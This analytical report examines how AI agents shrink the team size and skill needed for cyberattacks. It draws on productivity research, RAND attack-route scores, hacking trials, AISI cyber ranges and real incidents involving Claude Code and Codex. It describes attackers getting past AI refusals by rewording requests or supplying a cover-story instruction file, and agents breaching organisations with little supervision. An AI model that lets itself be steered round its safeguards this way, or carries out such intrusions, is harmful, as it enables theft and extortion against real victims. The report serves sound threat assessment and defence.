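Most software work is harder to check, and AI has increased its final output much less than its first drafts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, and measured coding activity in commits, which are bundles of related changes to a program.

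Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions for users). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, which became the bottleneck because people still have to review changes and prepare the release.

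The two measures imply different team sizes. Seven people can do the work of 19 if output per person rises by 180%, but the same work still takes 15 people if output per person rises by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how well AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures this, was 0.25. At zero, the two would be useless without each other, so 0.25 means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. A simplified version of their formula, with made-up equal weights, shows how strong this effect is:

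output = (½A⁻³ + ½P⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work arriving from AI and P is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If A grows without limit, output rises only to about 1.26. If AI supplies unlimited code and the organisation keeps output the same, P can fall to about 0.79. Even fully automating one stage would therefore reduce the number of people needed at the next stage by only about a fifth.

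Attackers might escape part of this bottleneck because they don't have customers. A company reviews code partly so that it will keep working and other programmers can understand it years later, but a criminal's tool may only have to work once. A group that is willing to fail often or be discovered can skip much of the checking, so its team could shrink by nearly as much as the rise in coding activity suggests. An espionage group that hopes to stay hidden for a year needs to keep more of its reviewers and testers.

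The 30% figure may also understate AI's contribution, since a release can contain more improvements than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps in any of the four app marketplaces they examined. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had not yet found them.

Other research on programmers shows how much depends on who supervises the AI. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, but also later studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports on an analysis of 30 million contributions from about 160,000 developers, which found that less experienced programmers used AI the most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects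 among less active developers. Both results can be true, because an experienced programmer may post little code on GitHub.

### Jobs that still need people

Most jobs in a hacking team consist of reading, writing code or typing commands, and AI can do at least part of each. It can search software for flaws, write and test tools, maintain servers and translate documents, which together take up many of the team's hours. AI agents can also cover night shifts, so a post that needed five people to staff around the clock may need only one person, whom the agents can wake.

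The jobs that are hard to automate mostly take fewer hours, but they require a person's presence, authority or relationships. In choosing a target, for example, AI can map networks and suggest whose computers to attack, but somebody has to decide what the operation is for and what risks are acceptable. One person can do this, so this job alone puts the minimum team size at one.

**Recruiting insiders.** An employee who helps an attacker risks prison and has to believe that the money, or the threat, is real. AI can find employees with debts or grievances and keep up conversations with many of them at once. Someone still has to arrange the payment, and a cautious employee may want to meet that person. RAND scored the feasibility of each of its 38 attack routes from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribery and extortion both scored 1 for a single professional but 4 for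 a team of ten, the same as for state-backed groups at RAND's OC4 level.

The difficulty also depends on what the attacker wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of ideas about how to build AI systems, which an employee can give away in a casual conversation. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence (gathering information from people) the highest-priority threat and rated it highly feasible even for weak attackers. A chatbot posing as a recruiter or fellow researcher could have that conversation without anyone meeting the employee. It would be much less useful for persuading an employee to carry a hard drive out of a building.

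**Gaining physical access.** Some operations need a person to enter a building, plug in a device or get within range of a wireless network. This rarely takes a large staff or expensive equipment. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also scored a team of ten the same as a state-backed group on planting portable devices. AI can help plan the visit, but it can't reduce the number of people who must be there. If an operation needs visits to three cities on the same day, it needs at least three people.

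**Judging what stolen material is worth.** AI can read and translate far more than a team of analysts can, which addresses the main difficulty HarfangLab identified at i-Soon. It is less clear that AI can tell which documents matter. A document's value depends on what the client already knows, what the client plans to do and whether the document is genuine. A state's analysts can compare a stolen file with intercepted calls and reports from agents, whereas a small group usually has only the file.

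Stolen material may also be of little use to the people who stole it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipe for training an AI model has value only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to follow it. A small group could sell the recipe to such an organisation, but finding a buyer and turning stolen data into money is a separate job.

**Acquiring access over decades.** The top state operations start with access the state already has. RAND cites press reports that US agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants" on other people's systems. A new group can't get such access by working faster. An implant placed in equipment ten years ago may now be inside a network that nobody can enter from outside, and an official recruited as a student may now run a ministry.

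AI might make some of this head start less valuable. RAND assumes that states can draw on many zero-days at once, and on techniques that outsiders may not learn about for years. If AI lets a small team find a new zero-day whenever it needs one, the team has less use for a stockpile. A state would keep its advantage where access depends on hardware, human agents or a telecoms company's cooperation.

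### Which state-only routes could AI open?

RAND thought eight routes were likely infeasible below OC4. They are a useful test because they distinguish what states can do from what criminal groups can do, and AI can remove that difference only where it comes from states having more labour. RAND's table of scores also includes a ninth route, military takeover, but it scored above 1 only at OC5. The last two columns of the following table are inferences from what each route involves, not RAND's assessments.

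| Route | Score at OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Main obstacle | Could AI labour open it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in a product or standard | 1 | 2 | 2 | Influence over what the target uses | In part |
| Reconstructing an AI model from its answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | Research skill and many queries | Plausibly |
| Inferring secrets from side channels, such as timing or radio emissions | 1 | 2 | 3 | Measurements, often taken nearby | In part |
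| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 | People on site | No |
| Penetrating hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 | Possession of the device, laboratory equipment | Analysis only |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 | Armed people | No |
| Getting an agent hired by the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | A person who can pass vetting | In part, for remote jobs |
| Using power over the target organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 | Influence, such as an investor's | No |

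Reconstructing a model is the best candidate for AI to take over, because it consists almost entirely of research and computing. RAND said this route could change very rapidly. Even so, it gave states at OC5 only a 40–60% chance of success, so even 1,000 experts could fail. The target can also make reconstruction harder by limiting how many queries it answers.

Planting a backdoor can take more patience than influence. In 2024 an engineer discovered one in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years contributing useful work to the project and earning its maintainer's trust. AI agents could let a small group do this kind of work on many projects at once. The agents would be less useful for weakening a commercial product or an official standard, where the attacker needs influence over a company or a committee.

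AI could also help an agent get hired by preparing applications, and could then do much of the agent's work. This would work best for remote jobs. A person would still have to appear on site or pass a background check if the employer requires it. AI could speed up the difficult analysis involved in side-channel attacks and attacks on hardware security, but the attacker first has to get close enough to take measurements or obtain the device. AI labour barely helps with the remaining three routes.

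These scores are rough. RAND's experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking, but they disagreed widely about physical access and human intelligence and considered the routes specific to AI systems very uncertain. Seven of the eight fall into these groups or, like side channels, drew especially varied opinions. "Infeasible" is also a strong word for a chance of success of up to 20%. If each attempt had a 10% chance and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. AI makes it easy to repeat a job application or a software contribution, but not an armed break-in.

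A small group may not need any of the eight. RAND gave OC3, the ten-person team, a score of at least 2 on 29 of the 38 routes, and an attacker needs only one chain of routes that works. AI might therefore matter more on routes that such a team could already attempt with modest success. OC3 scored 2 on direct access to large numbers of zero-days and 3 on finding less secure copies of the data, while OC4 scored 4 and 5. Both jobs involve long searches through code or networks, which AI agents can do.

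RAND's scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security. Against that company, AI could bring a team of ten close to a state's chance of success without opening any of the attack routes that only states can use. Attackers would still need people who can get inside if the target had disconnected its most valuable systems from the internet and put guards at the door.

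## In controlled tests, does AI help novices or experts more?

In hacking tests, researchers have found both skill-levelling, where AI helps less skilled people more and narrows the gap between them and experts, and skill amplification, where it helps skilled people more and widens the gap. The result depends on how hard the task is, how much of it the AI can do unaided, and whether researchers measure success or speed.

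### RAND's trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises on purpose-built systems where participants prove success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of linked steps towards one goal. Half the participants could use chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

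On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Most of these effects were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced differences of that size. If the 157 people were split evenly into novices and technical participants, each with and without AI, every group had about 39 members. With completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 22 points either way, which is larger than the 18-point gain. The contrast between 18 points and 5 is even less certain, because both numbers are uncertain. The trial is therefore suggestive but not conclusive evidence of skill-levelling, and it doesn't rule out a large benefit from chatbots.

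AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each chain and much less on later ones. Aguirre and colleagues call the early gain "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A group that used chatbots could make a recruit useful sooner, but would still need someone else to finish the work.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average, and the figures could understate how much time AI saves a given person.

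The chatbots' safeguards also hindered participants. Of those with AI, half had at least one request refused, and about a fifth had to follow up three or more times after a refusal. An attacker would lose less time with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, such models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking, and AISI has since found a smaller gap.

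The trial included no top experts because it was designed to study attackers below that level. Its most skilled participants were technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The trial can therefore compare beginners with moderately skilled people, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot would help someone who could already complete the hard chains. A chatbot couldn't raise that person's success rate, but it might halve the time they needed.

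### Agents on the same challenges

In its June 2026 follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of to people. Running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees came to less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

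The models in the follow-up were newer than those in the trial, and they carried out the steps themselves instead of advising a person. The follow-up can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also didn't test novices, since the researchers typed the prompts. A beginner would have to install the agent, which RAND thinks some would find daunting, though a chatbot can help with that. The cost may also have been low partly because one model took advantage of what a different model had already done to a target.

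Even so, uplift means something different in the follow-up. In the trial, AI helped a person do the task, so the result depended on the person. When an agent does the whole task, everyone who can start it gets roughly the same result. A novice can then get a task done that they couldn't do before, while an expert who could already do it only saves time. Trial participants had eight hours, whereas the agent took under an hour and needed hardly any attention, so an expert could hand over several such tasks and work on something else.

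RAND's result complicates the prediction from Ide and Talamàs's economic model that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people. In the model, experts gain because they handle the problems that the AI can't. RAND's agent met no such problems, so expertise gave no advantage.

### Targets that fight back

RAND's challenges used passive targets, which have flaws for the attacker to find and nobody watching. Success on such targets overstates how well an agent would do against a real organisation, because the designers have made sure that a solution exists and the agent knows it has succeeded when it finds the hidden text. The agent can also try hundreds of approaches without anyone blocking its connection or changing the passwords.

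Even a small risk of discovery adds up over a long intrusion. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agent has to make 100 moves inside a network and each move carries a 2% chance that defenders remove the agent. It would complete all 100 moves in only 13% of attempts.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its early ranges had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, and models soon mastered them. In spring 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

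AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It had stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both would fit within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows at OC1, the lowest level of its scale.

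This result doesn't show that anyone with $1,000 could break into a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Software on the network's computers could block malicious programs automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was responding to the attack. The network was also small and had no real users. A router fault let the models skip part of the break-in by giving them a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that a person steering the agent could improve the results, though it did not measure by how much.

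*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on several simulated networks, first without defenders and then against AI agents that fixed weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded to them. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without defenders and between 0% and 55% with them.

A defender's effect varied with the network. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace. A smaller defending model detected the intruder there ten times faster, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker still captured 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

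These defenders had advantages that few real defenders have. In the most effective set-up on one group of networks, the defending agent had full control of every machine and could repair them all during the attack. Many companies would hesitate to give an AI agent that much control. Part of the benefit came from fixing flaws, which a company could do before any attack. Most of the researchers worked for a robotics security company or for the firm that supplied some of the ranges, so they had a commercial interest in showing that ranges need defenders.

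The tests took place in April 2026 or earlier, so the attackers were weaker than GPT-6 Astra. The results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would perform against an alert human team, or against defenders using an equally good model.

### What skilled people gain

The strongest evidence for skill-levelling comes from reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. Hackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malicious programs. Researchers at two universities and EURECOM, a French research institute, recruited 24 novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person solved one challenge with AI and another without, so the researchers could compare each person's two results.

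AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices understood a program, bringing them to the level of experts. The experts' rate did not change significantly. They recognised standard algorithms two to three times faster with AI, but often spent the time they saved on the unfamiliar parts of the program.

False leads cancelled some of the benefit. In about 20% of sessions, participants pursued mistaken AI suggestions, such as flaws that didn't exist, and spent up to twice as long as they otherwise would have. Experts followed these leads too. The AI summarised code, suggested names for its parts and answered questions, but it did not carry out a task from start to finish, so the study provides little evidence about agents.

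A competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, gives a different picture. Over three days, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them worked on 36 challenges, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* breaks down the results by how well the teams performed:

| Comparison of AI teams with human-only teams | Result |
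|---|---|
| Solve rate, all active teams | 3.2 times as high |
| Solve rate, top 5% of teams | 1.7 times as high (27% against 16%) |
| Speed, elite teams | 312% faster, or about four times as fast |
| Speed, lower-performing teams | 12.5% slower |

Experienced teams gained the most speed from AI, which is skill amplification. But AI made less difference to the top teams' solve rates than to solve rates overall, which looks more like skill-levelling. Hack The Box concluded that the elite teams gained speed rather than skill. The weaker teams often got stuck in loops because they did not oversee their agents well.

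Speed is the more useful measure for team size. A team that works four times as fast needs a quarter of the hours for the same challenges, so it could in principle manage with fewer people.

However, the comparison is weak evidence of cause and effect because teams chose whether to use AI. The 120 that did may have been better prepared or more ambitious. Because the ranking was by performance, "elite teams with AI" may also include average teams that reached the top only because they used AI. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared about six teams with about 48. Hack The Box also sells training, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI works best for trained users.

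Another study of a live competition, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), does support that conclusion. People with more expertise gave the AI richer technical detail and got better results. Novices wrote poor prompts, which led to errors and failed tasks.

### Experienced testers with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a better-controlled test of experienced penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and gave one of each pair, chosen at random, an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is not among the strongest models. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

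The testers with AI averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they demonstrated, compared with 26.75 for those without it. The tester with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135.

Reaching the internal network was harder than finding weaknesses at its edge, and it is a better measure of a real intrusion. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI reached it, compared with three of the 20 without. When the researchers ran the agent on its own, it scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application at the edge, where it found many weaknesses but no way in. One tester started on the same application but told the agent to switch to another when progress stalled, and then reached the internal network.

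The people and the agent therefore achieved more together than either did alone. This fits the model in *The Turing Valley*, where people and AI each know things that the other doesn't. But the agent made only one run, so its failure to get inside could be bad luck. Eight hours may also have been too short, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took nearly twice as long.

The participants spent a lot of effort supervising the agent. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, about 57 per tester, or one every eight or nine minutes. Nearly half told the agent what to do next, and about a fifth restricted or stopped what it was doing. A person who has to intervene that often could hardly run several agents at once. In the researchers' survey of practising testers, 60 people said they mostly hand the agent a whole goal, and 46 of them still had to intervene.

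AI also made some of the testers less inventive. Twelve of the 13 who reached the internal network with AI got in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through the network's gateway, which none of the testers with AI managed to exploit. A small team with one agent may therefore lose some of a larger team's variety of approaches.

The testers also had to check the agent's reports. Independent experts rejected 25.5% of the findings that testers with AI submitted. The rate without AI was about 19%, so most of the extra checking came from having more candidate findings to examine, 411 instead of 139. Attackers don't have to write such reports, but they do need to know which of their break-ins worked.

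Yu and colleagues showed that experienced people can gain a great deal from AI, but their sample included no novices, so they could not show that experts gain more. The EURECOM study found no such gain for experts, but its AI only helped with reading code. In the penetration test, the AI could also try an attack, read the result and adjust, and these tasks take up most of an expert's working time.

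### How both patterns arise

The same AI can narrow the gap between novices and experts on a short task and widen it on a long one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a task consists of equally difficult steps, all of which a person must complete. A chatbot raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, and an expert's from 90% to 95%. The chance of completing the whole task is the chance of completing one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

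| Who does the task | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Novice with a chatbot | 70% | 49% | 2.8% |
| Expert | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| Expert with a chatbot | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Reliable agent, any user | 99% | 98% | 90% |

On the two-step task, the chatbot adds 24 percentage points to the novice's success rate and only 9 to the expert's, because the expert already usually succeeds and has little room to improve. On the ten-step task, it adds 25 points for the expert and fewer than 3 for the novice, even though it helps the novice more at each step. The novice still almost always fails, because one failed step ruins the whole attempt. With these figures, the expert gains more than the novice on tasks of five or more steps.

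RAND's trial fits this account. Novices seemed to gain more than technical participants on the easiest chain, while almost everyone scored at the bottom of the scale on the harder ones. Hack The Box found that AI's advantage peaked on challenges of medium difficulty, at 3.89 times the human-only result, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. No team with AI solved the three most difficult challenges. One would expect a peak in the middle if people can already do the easiest tasks and AI can't yet do the hardest.

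Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers. On the ten-step task, the chatbot makes the novice nearly 30 times as likely to succeed and the expert less than twice as likely. But the novice still fails 97% of the time, so a company worried about a single determined attacker should look at the chance of success. The 30-fold increase matters more when a very large number of novices might try.

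Agents help novices more than experts once they are reliable enough to do every step. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete the ten-step task 90% of the time for anyone who can start it. The novice's success rate would rise from 0.1% to 90%, and the expert's from 35% to 90%. RAND saw this pattern between its trial and its follow-up.

With a less reliable agent, experts regain their advantage. If the agent succeeds at 80% of steps, a novice who doesn't correct it would complete the ten-step task 11% of the time. An expert who catches and corrects half of its failures would raise the success rate to 90% for each step and 35% for the whole task. The agent that Yu and colleagues' testers used was more like this one, because someone had to notice that it was wasting time.

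So AI can help experts more with a task at first, then help novices more as it improves. While agents still fail at some steps, the people who can correct them gain most. Once the agents stop failing, novices catch up, and the experts' advantage shifts to harder tasks. The steps of a real intrusion vary in difficulty, so a team still needs an expert if the agent fails at even one step.

Such steps still exist, though there are fewer of them. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on finding zero-days in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so what people find difficult is only a rough guide to what agents can do. Neither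 model solved any "elite" challenges. A group that needs a flaw of that kind would still have to recruit or pay one of the few people able to find it.

### Testing team size directly

None of these experiments assigned people to hacking teams of different sizes. Yu and colleagues, RAND and EURECOM tested individuals, while Hack The Box let participants form their own teams. The Procter & Gamble experiment compared individuals with pairs, but its participants were developing product ideas.

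The penetration test allows a rough estimate. Without AI, 15% of testers reached the internal network. If several of them worked separately on the same target, the chance that at least one would get inside is:

chance of success = 1 − 0.85ⁿ

Here n is the number of testers. The chance is 62% with six unassisted testers and 68% with seven. One tester with AI had a 65% chance, so on this measure one person with AI did as well as six or seven without it.

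The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three successes among 20 people. The true success rate without AI could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, which would make one assisted tester equivalent to anywhere from about two unassisted people to more than 30. The formula also assumes that teammates work independently. In practice they would share what they found and divide up the network, so fewer of them might be enough.

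A trial of team size would randomly assign experienced penetration testers to work alone, in pairs or in fours, with or without AI agents. Each team would have two weeks to get into a private network, find certain documents and work out what they mean, while human defenders tried to stop the team. The task should require several kinds of expertise, including a foreign language. Otherwise the trial would measure only how much work a team can do, not its need for different skills.

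Some details of the design would affect the answer:

- Every team should have the same budget for AI, whatever its size. If each person had a separate budget, larger teams would get more AI as well as more people.
- The teams should attack several different networks, since agents tend to repeat the same route and one lucky entry point could decide the result.
- Some people should work separately in groups of four, with the group succeeding if any of them does. Comparing these groups with real teams of four would show how much comes from teamwork and how much from making more attempts.
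- Researchers should record how long people spend supervising the agents, because this limits how many agents one person can run.

The result would be two curves, one with AI and one without, showing how the success rate rises with team size. If a team of four without AI and one person with AI both succeeded half the time, AI would have cut the minimum team size from four to one at that standard and deadline. Counting a team as successful only if the defenders never noticed it might give a different answer from the same data.

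With 20 teams in each of the six main groups, the trial would need 280 people. If each worked 80 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, pay would total about $2.2 million. A smaller version could compare 20 individuals with AI against 20 teams of four without it. That would take 100 people and about $800,000, but it could reliably detect only a difference in success rates of roughly 40 to 45 percentage points or more.

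A test would also need separate groups of novices with agents. If four novices with agents did no better than one, while four experts with agents did much better than one, the agents would be replacing labour but not judgement. If one novice with agents did as well as one expert with agents, a hostile group would no longer need to recruit anyone with experience for that kind of operation.

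## What have lone attackers and small teams done with AI?

Since mid-2025, investigators have caught individuals and small groups using AI agents to break into dozens of organisations at a time, and in one case more than 100. These attackers chose real victims, whereas the experiments described so far took place on practice networks. Many of the records of these attacks are unusually detailed because coding agents log every instruction their users type.

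### Attackers with little or unclear skill

The clearest case of a novice attacker using AI came to light in June 2026. A man had copied Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the man's entire working directory and gave it to OALABS, a group of security researchers. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

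The man's instructions were mostly short and vague. He told Claude to look into a target, and Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had access and collected the data. After each success, it wrote a report that put a dollar value on the data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution that he seemed to lack. Claude raised only nine policy objections across the sessions and Codex raised one, and he got past most of them by rewording his request.

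AI enabled this beginner to do the technical work of the break-ins, but he did much worse at selling the stolen data and hiding his identity. The two agents raised most of their objections when he asked how to profit from the data. He eventually got a list of options, but nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. He also asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and location.

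It is harder to tell what kind of attacker was behind an earlier and better-known case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a single criminal who used Claude Code to steal data for extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, moved through the victims' networks, chose which files to take and read financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, but occasionally higher. Anthropic found the activity on its own service and banned the accounts.

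The criminal's main contribution was a file of standing instructions that gave the agent a cover story and listed preferred methods for each stage of an attack. A beginner would have had trouble writing this file without help. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person can now do what took a team "if you're a sophisticated actor", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. If Klein meant that this criminal was skilled, the case is evidence of AI replacing labour, and far fewer people could repeat it than if the criminal was a novice.

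By autumn 2026, an attacker could get results with much less instruction. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the web for copies of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents, that users had accidentally left open to view. He found about two dozen being used maliciously and watched what the agents did. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Claims Journal, describes the most prolific user, a Chinese speaker. This hacker's instructions totalled fewer than 100 Chinese characters, or a few sentences. In about three weeks from 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded with more than 100. The AI fees were roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

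A successful break-in typically took 23 hours, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours. A person working 40 hours a week works 120 hours in three weeks, so at the agents' pace, the successful break-ins alone would have occupied about 19 people full time. Some of the work was also difficult. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, told Reuters, "It's not script kiddie stuff." In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they traced related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit it.

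But many of these break-ins may have done little harm. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a separate site that carried only product support information. Deere, which makes farm equipment, saw no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data, and Reuters could not establish how much the hacker took from the victims overall. For an espionage group, entering a public website is only the start of an intrusion. The hacker also failed at more than 90% of the sites, which hardly mattered to someone willing to break into any site that was vulnerable. It is hard to judge the hacker's skill from the short instructions, since an expert with a capable agent might also write only a few sentences.

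A lone attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 worked much harder than the Cairn user. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, which draws on research by Gambit Security, reports that the attacker typed 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which led to 5,317 commands. That is about five commands per prompt and about 120 prompts per agency. Claude Code ran around three-quarters of the remote commands. The testers in Yu and colleagues' trial directed their agent about as closely. Better models may explain part of the difference from the Cairn user, but breaking into government networks also takes more attention than attacking a long list of shopping sites.

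Attackers who don't understand the work are also less able to notice an agent's mistakes. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes the JadePuffer extortion case, in which the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. If so, the attacker could not have collected the payment. The attacker had also encrypted the victim's data in a way that made it unrecoverable.

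### Skilled individuals and small teams

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, compared many attackers by collecting the AI logs they had left on computers. It concluded in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Novices assembled malware that technically worked, but they could do little to repair or improve it. Skilled attackers built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems, or found series of zero-days to sell or disclose.

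One man in the Talos logs was an expert in bulk email but close to a novice at programming. In place of a programming team, he had an AI system build and operate a large mailing platform, sometimes with instructions as brief as "u do it". Throughout the period the logs cover, the platform's emails failed a standard check of their origin, and Gmail eventually limited their delivery. He often spotted implausible figures because he understood email, but he couldn't trace their causes in the code, so he couldn't supervise the AI's programming. That programming was poor, and the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had introduced.

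Talos judged people's skill partly from the same logs that showed their results, so it may have rated some as unskilled because they achieved little. Its finding is still consistent with the trials in which people had to correct an unreliable agent.

The most ambitious lone attacker on public record is probably a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker whom Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) labels GTG-50029. In spring 2026, the hacker targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, including parties, think tanks, media outlets and their software suppliers, and gained internal access to at least 14. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The exploit worked against at least four victims.

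The hacktivist also processed the stolen data, which included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this material with tens of millions of rows of data, some from earlier leaks, and built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist created the entire search platform alone, whereas i-Soon, with a whole company's staff, had struggled to process stolen data.

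Anthropic overstates this case by presenting it as an example of AI turning "low-level hacktivists" into advanced persistent threats. The hacktivist did tamper with a victim's backups, presumably to regain access after a clean-up, but the campaign lasted only about a month, whereas APT1's average intrusion lasted almost a year. The campaign also relied on stolen access to AI services. The hacktivist put stolen files on a public leak site, while an espionage group would normally try to keep its victims from noticing anything. It's unclear how skilled this person was before using AI.

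The group GTG-10007 probably worked from Changsha, China. Two of its members were computing undergraduates, but they were not beginners. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's internal systems and obtained citizens' names and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

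This group stood out for its continuous search for unknown flaws, which ran even while its members were away. AI agents examined security products and network equipment, suggested possible weaknesses, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of these systems in a laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Other agents wrote malware or studied foreign government networks, and a set of 13 gathered public military and government documents on a schedule.

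If the Changsha group was as small as it appears, AI let a small team develop its own exploits, which i-Soon seems to have been unable to do with a much larger staff. But Anthropic called the dozen or more findings "possible" zero-days, and a flaw that can be exploited in a laboratory may not provide a way into a defended network. The group's automated searches covered governments in several regions, but it did hands-on intrusion work only against victims in China.

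The Israeli security company Check Point discovered VoidLink, a malicious program for Linux servers, and first took it for a large development effort by an advanced group. The developer then left files exposed on a server, including plans that divided 30 weeks of work between three teams. The earliest plan dated from 27 November 2025, and by 4 December the program was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of it, "likely" under one person's direction.

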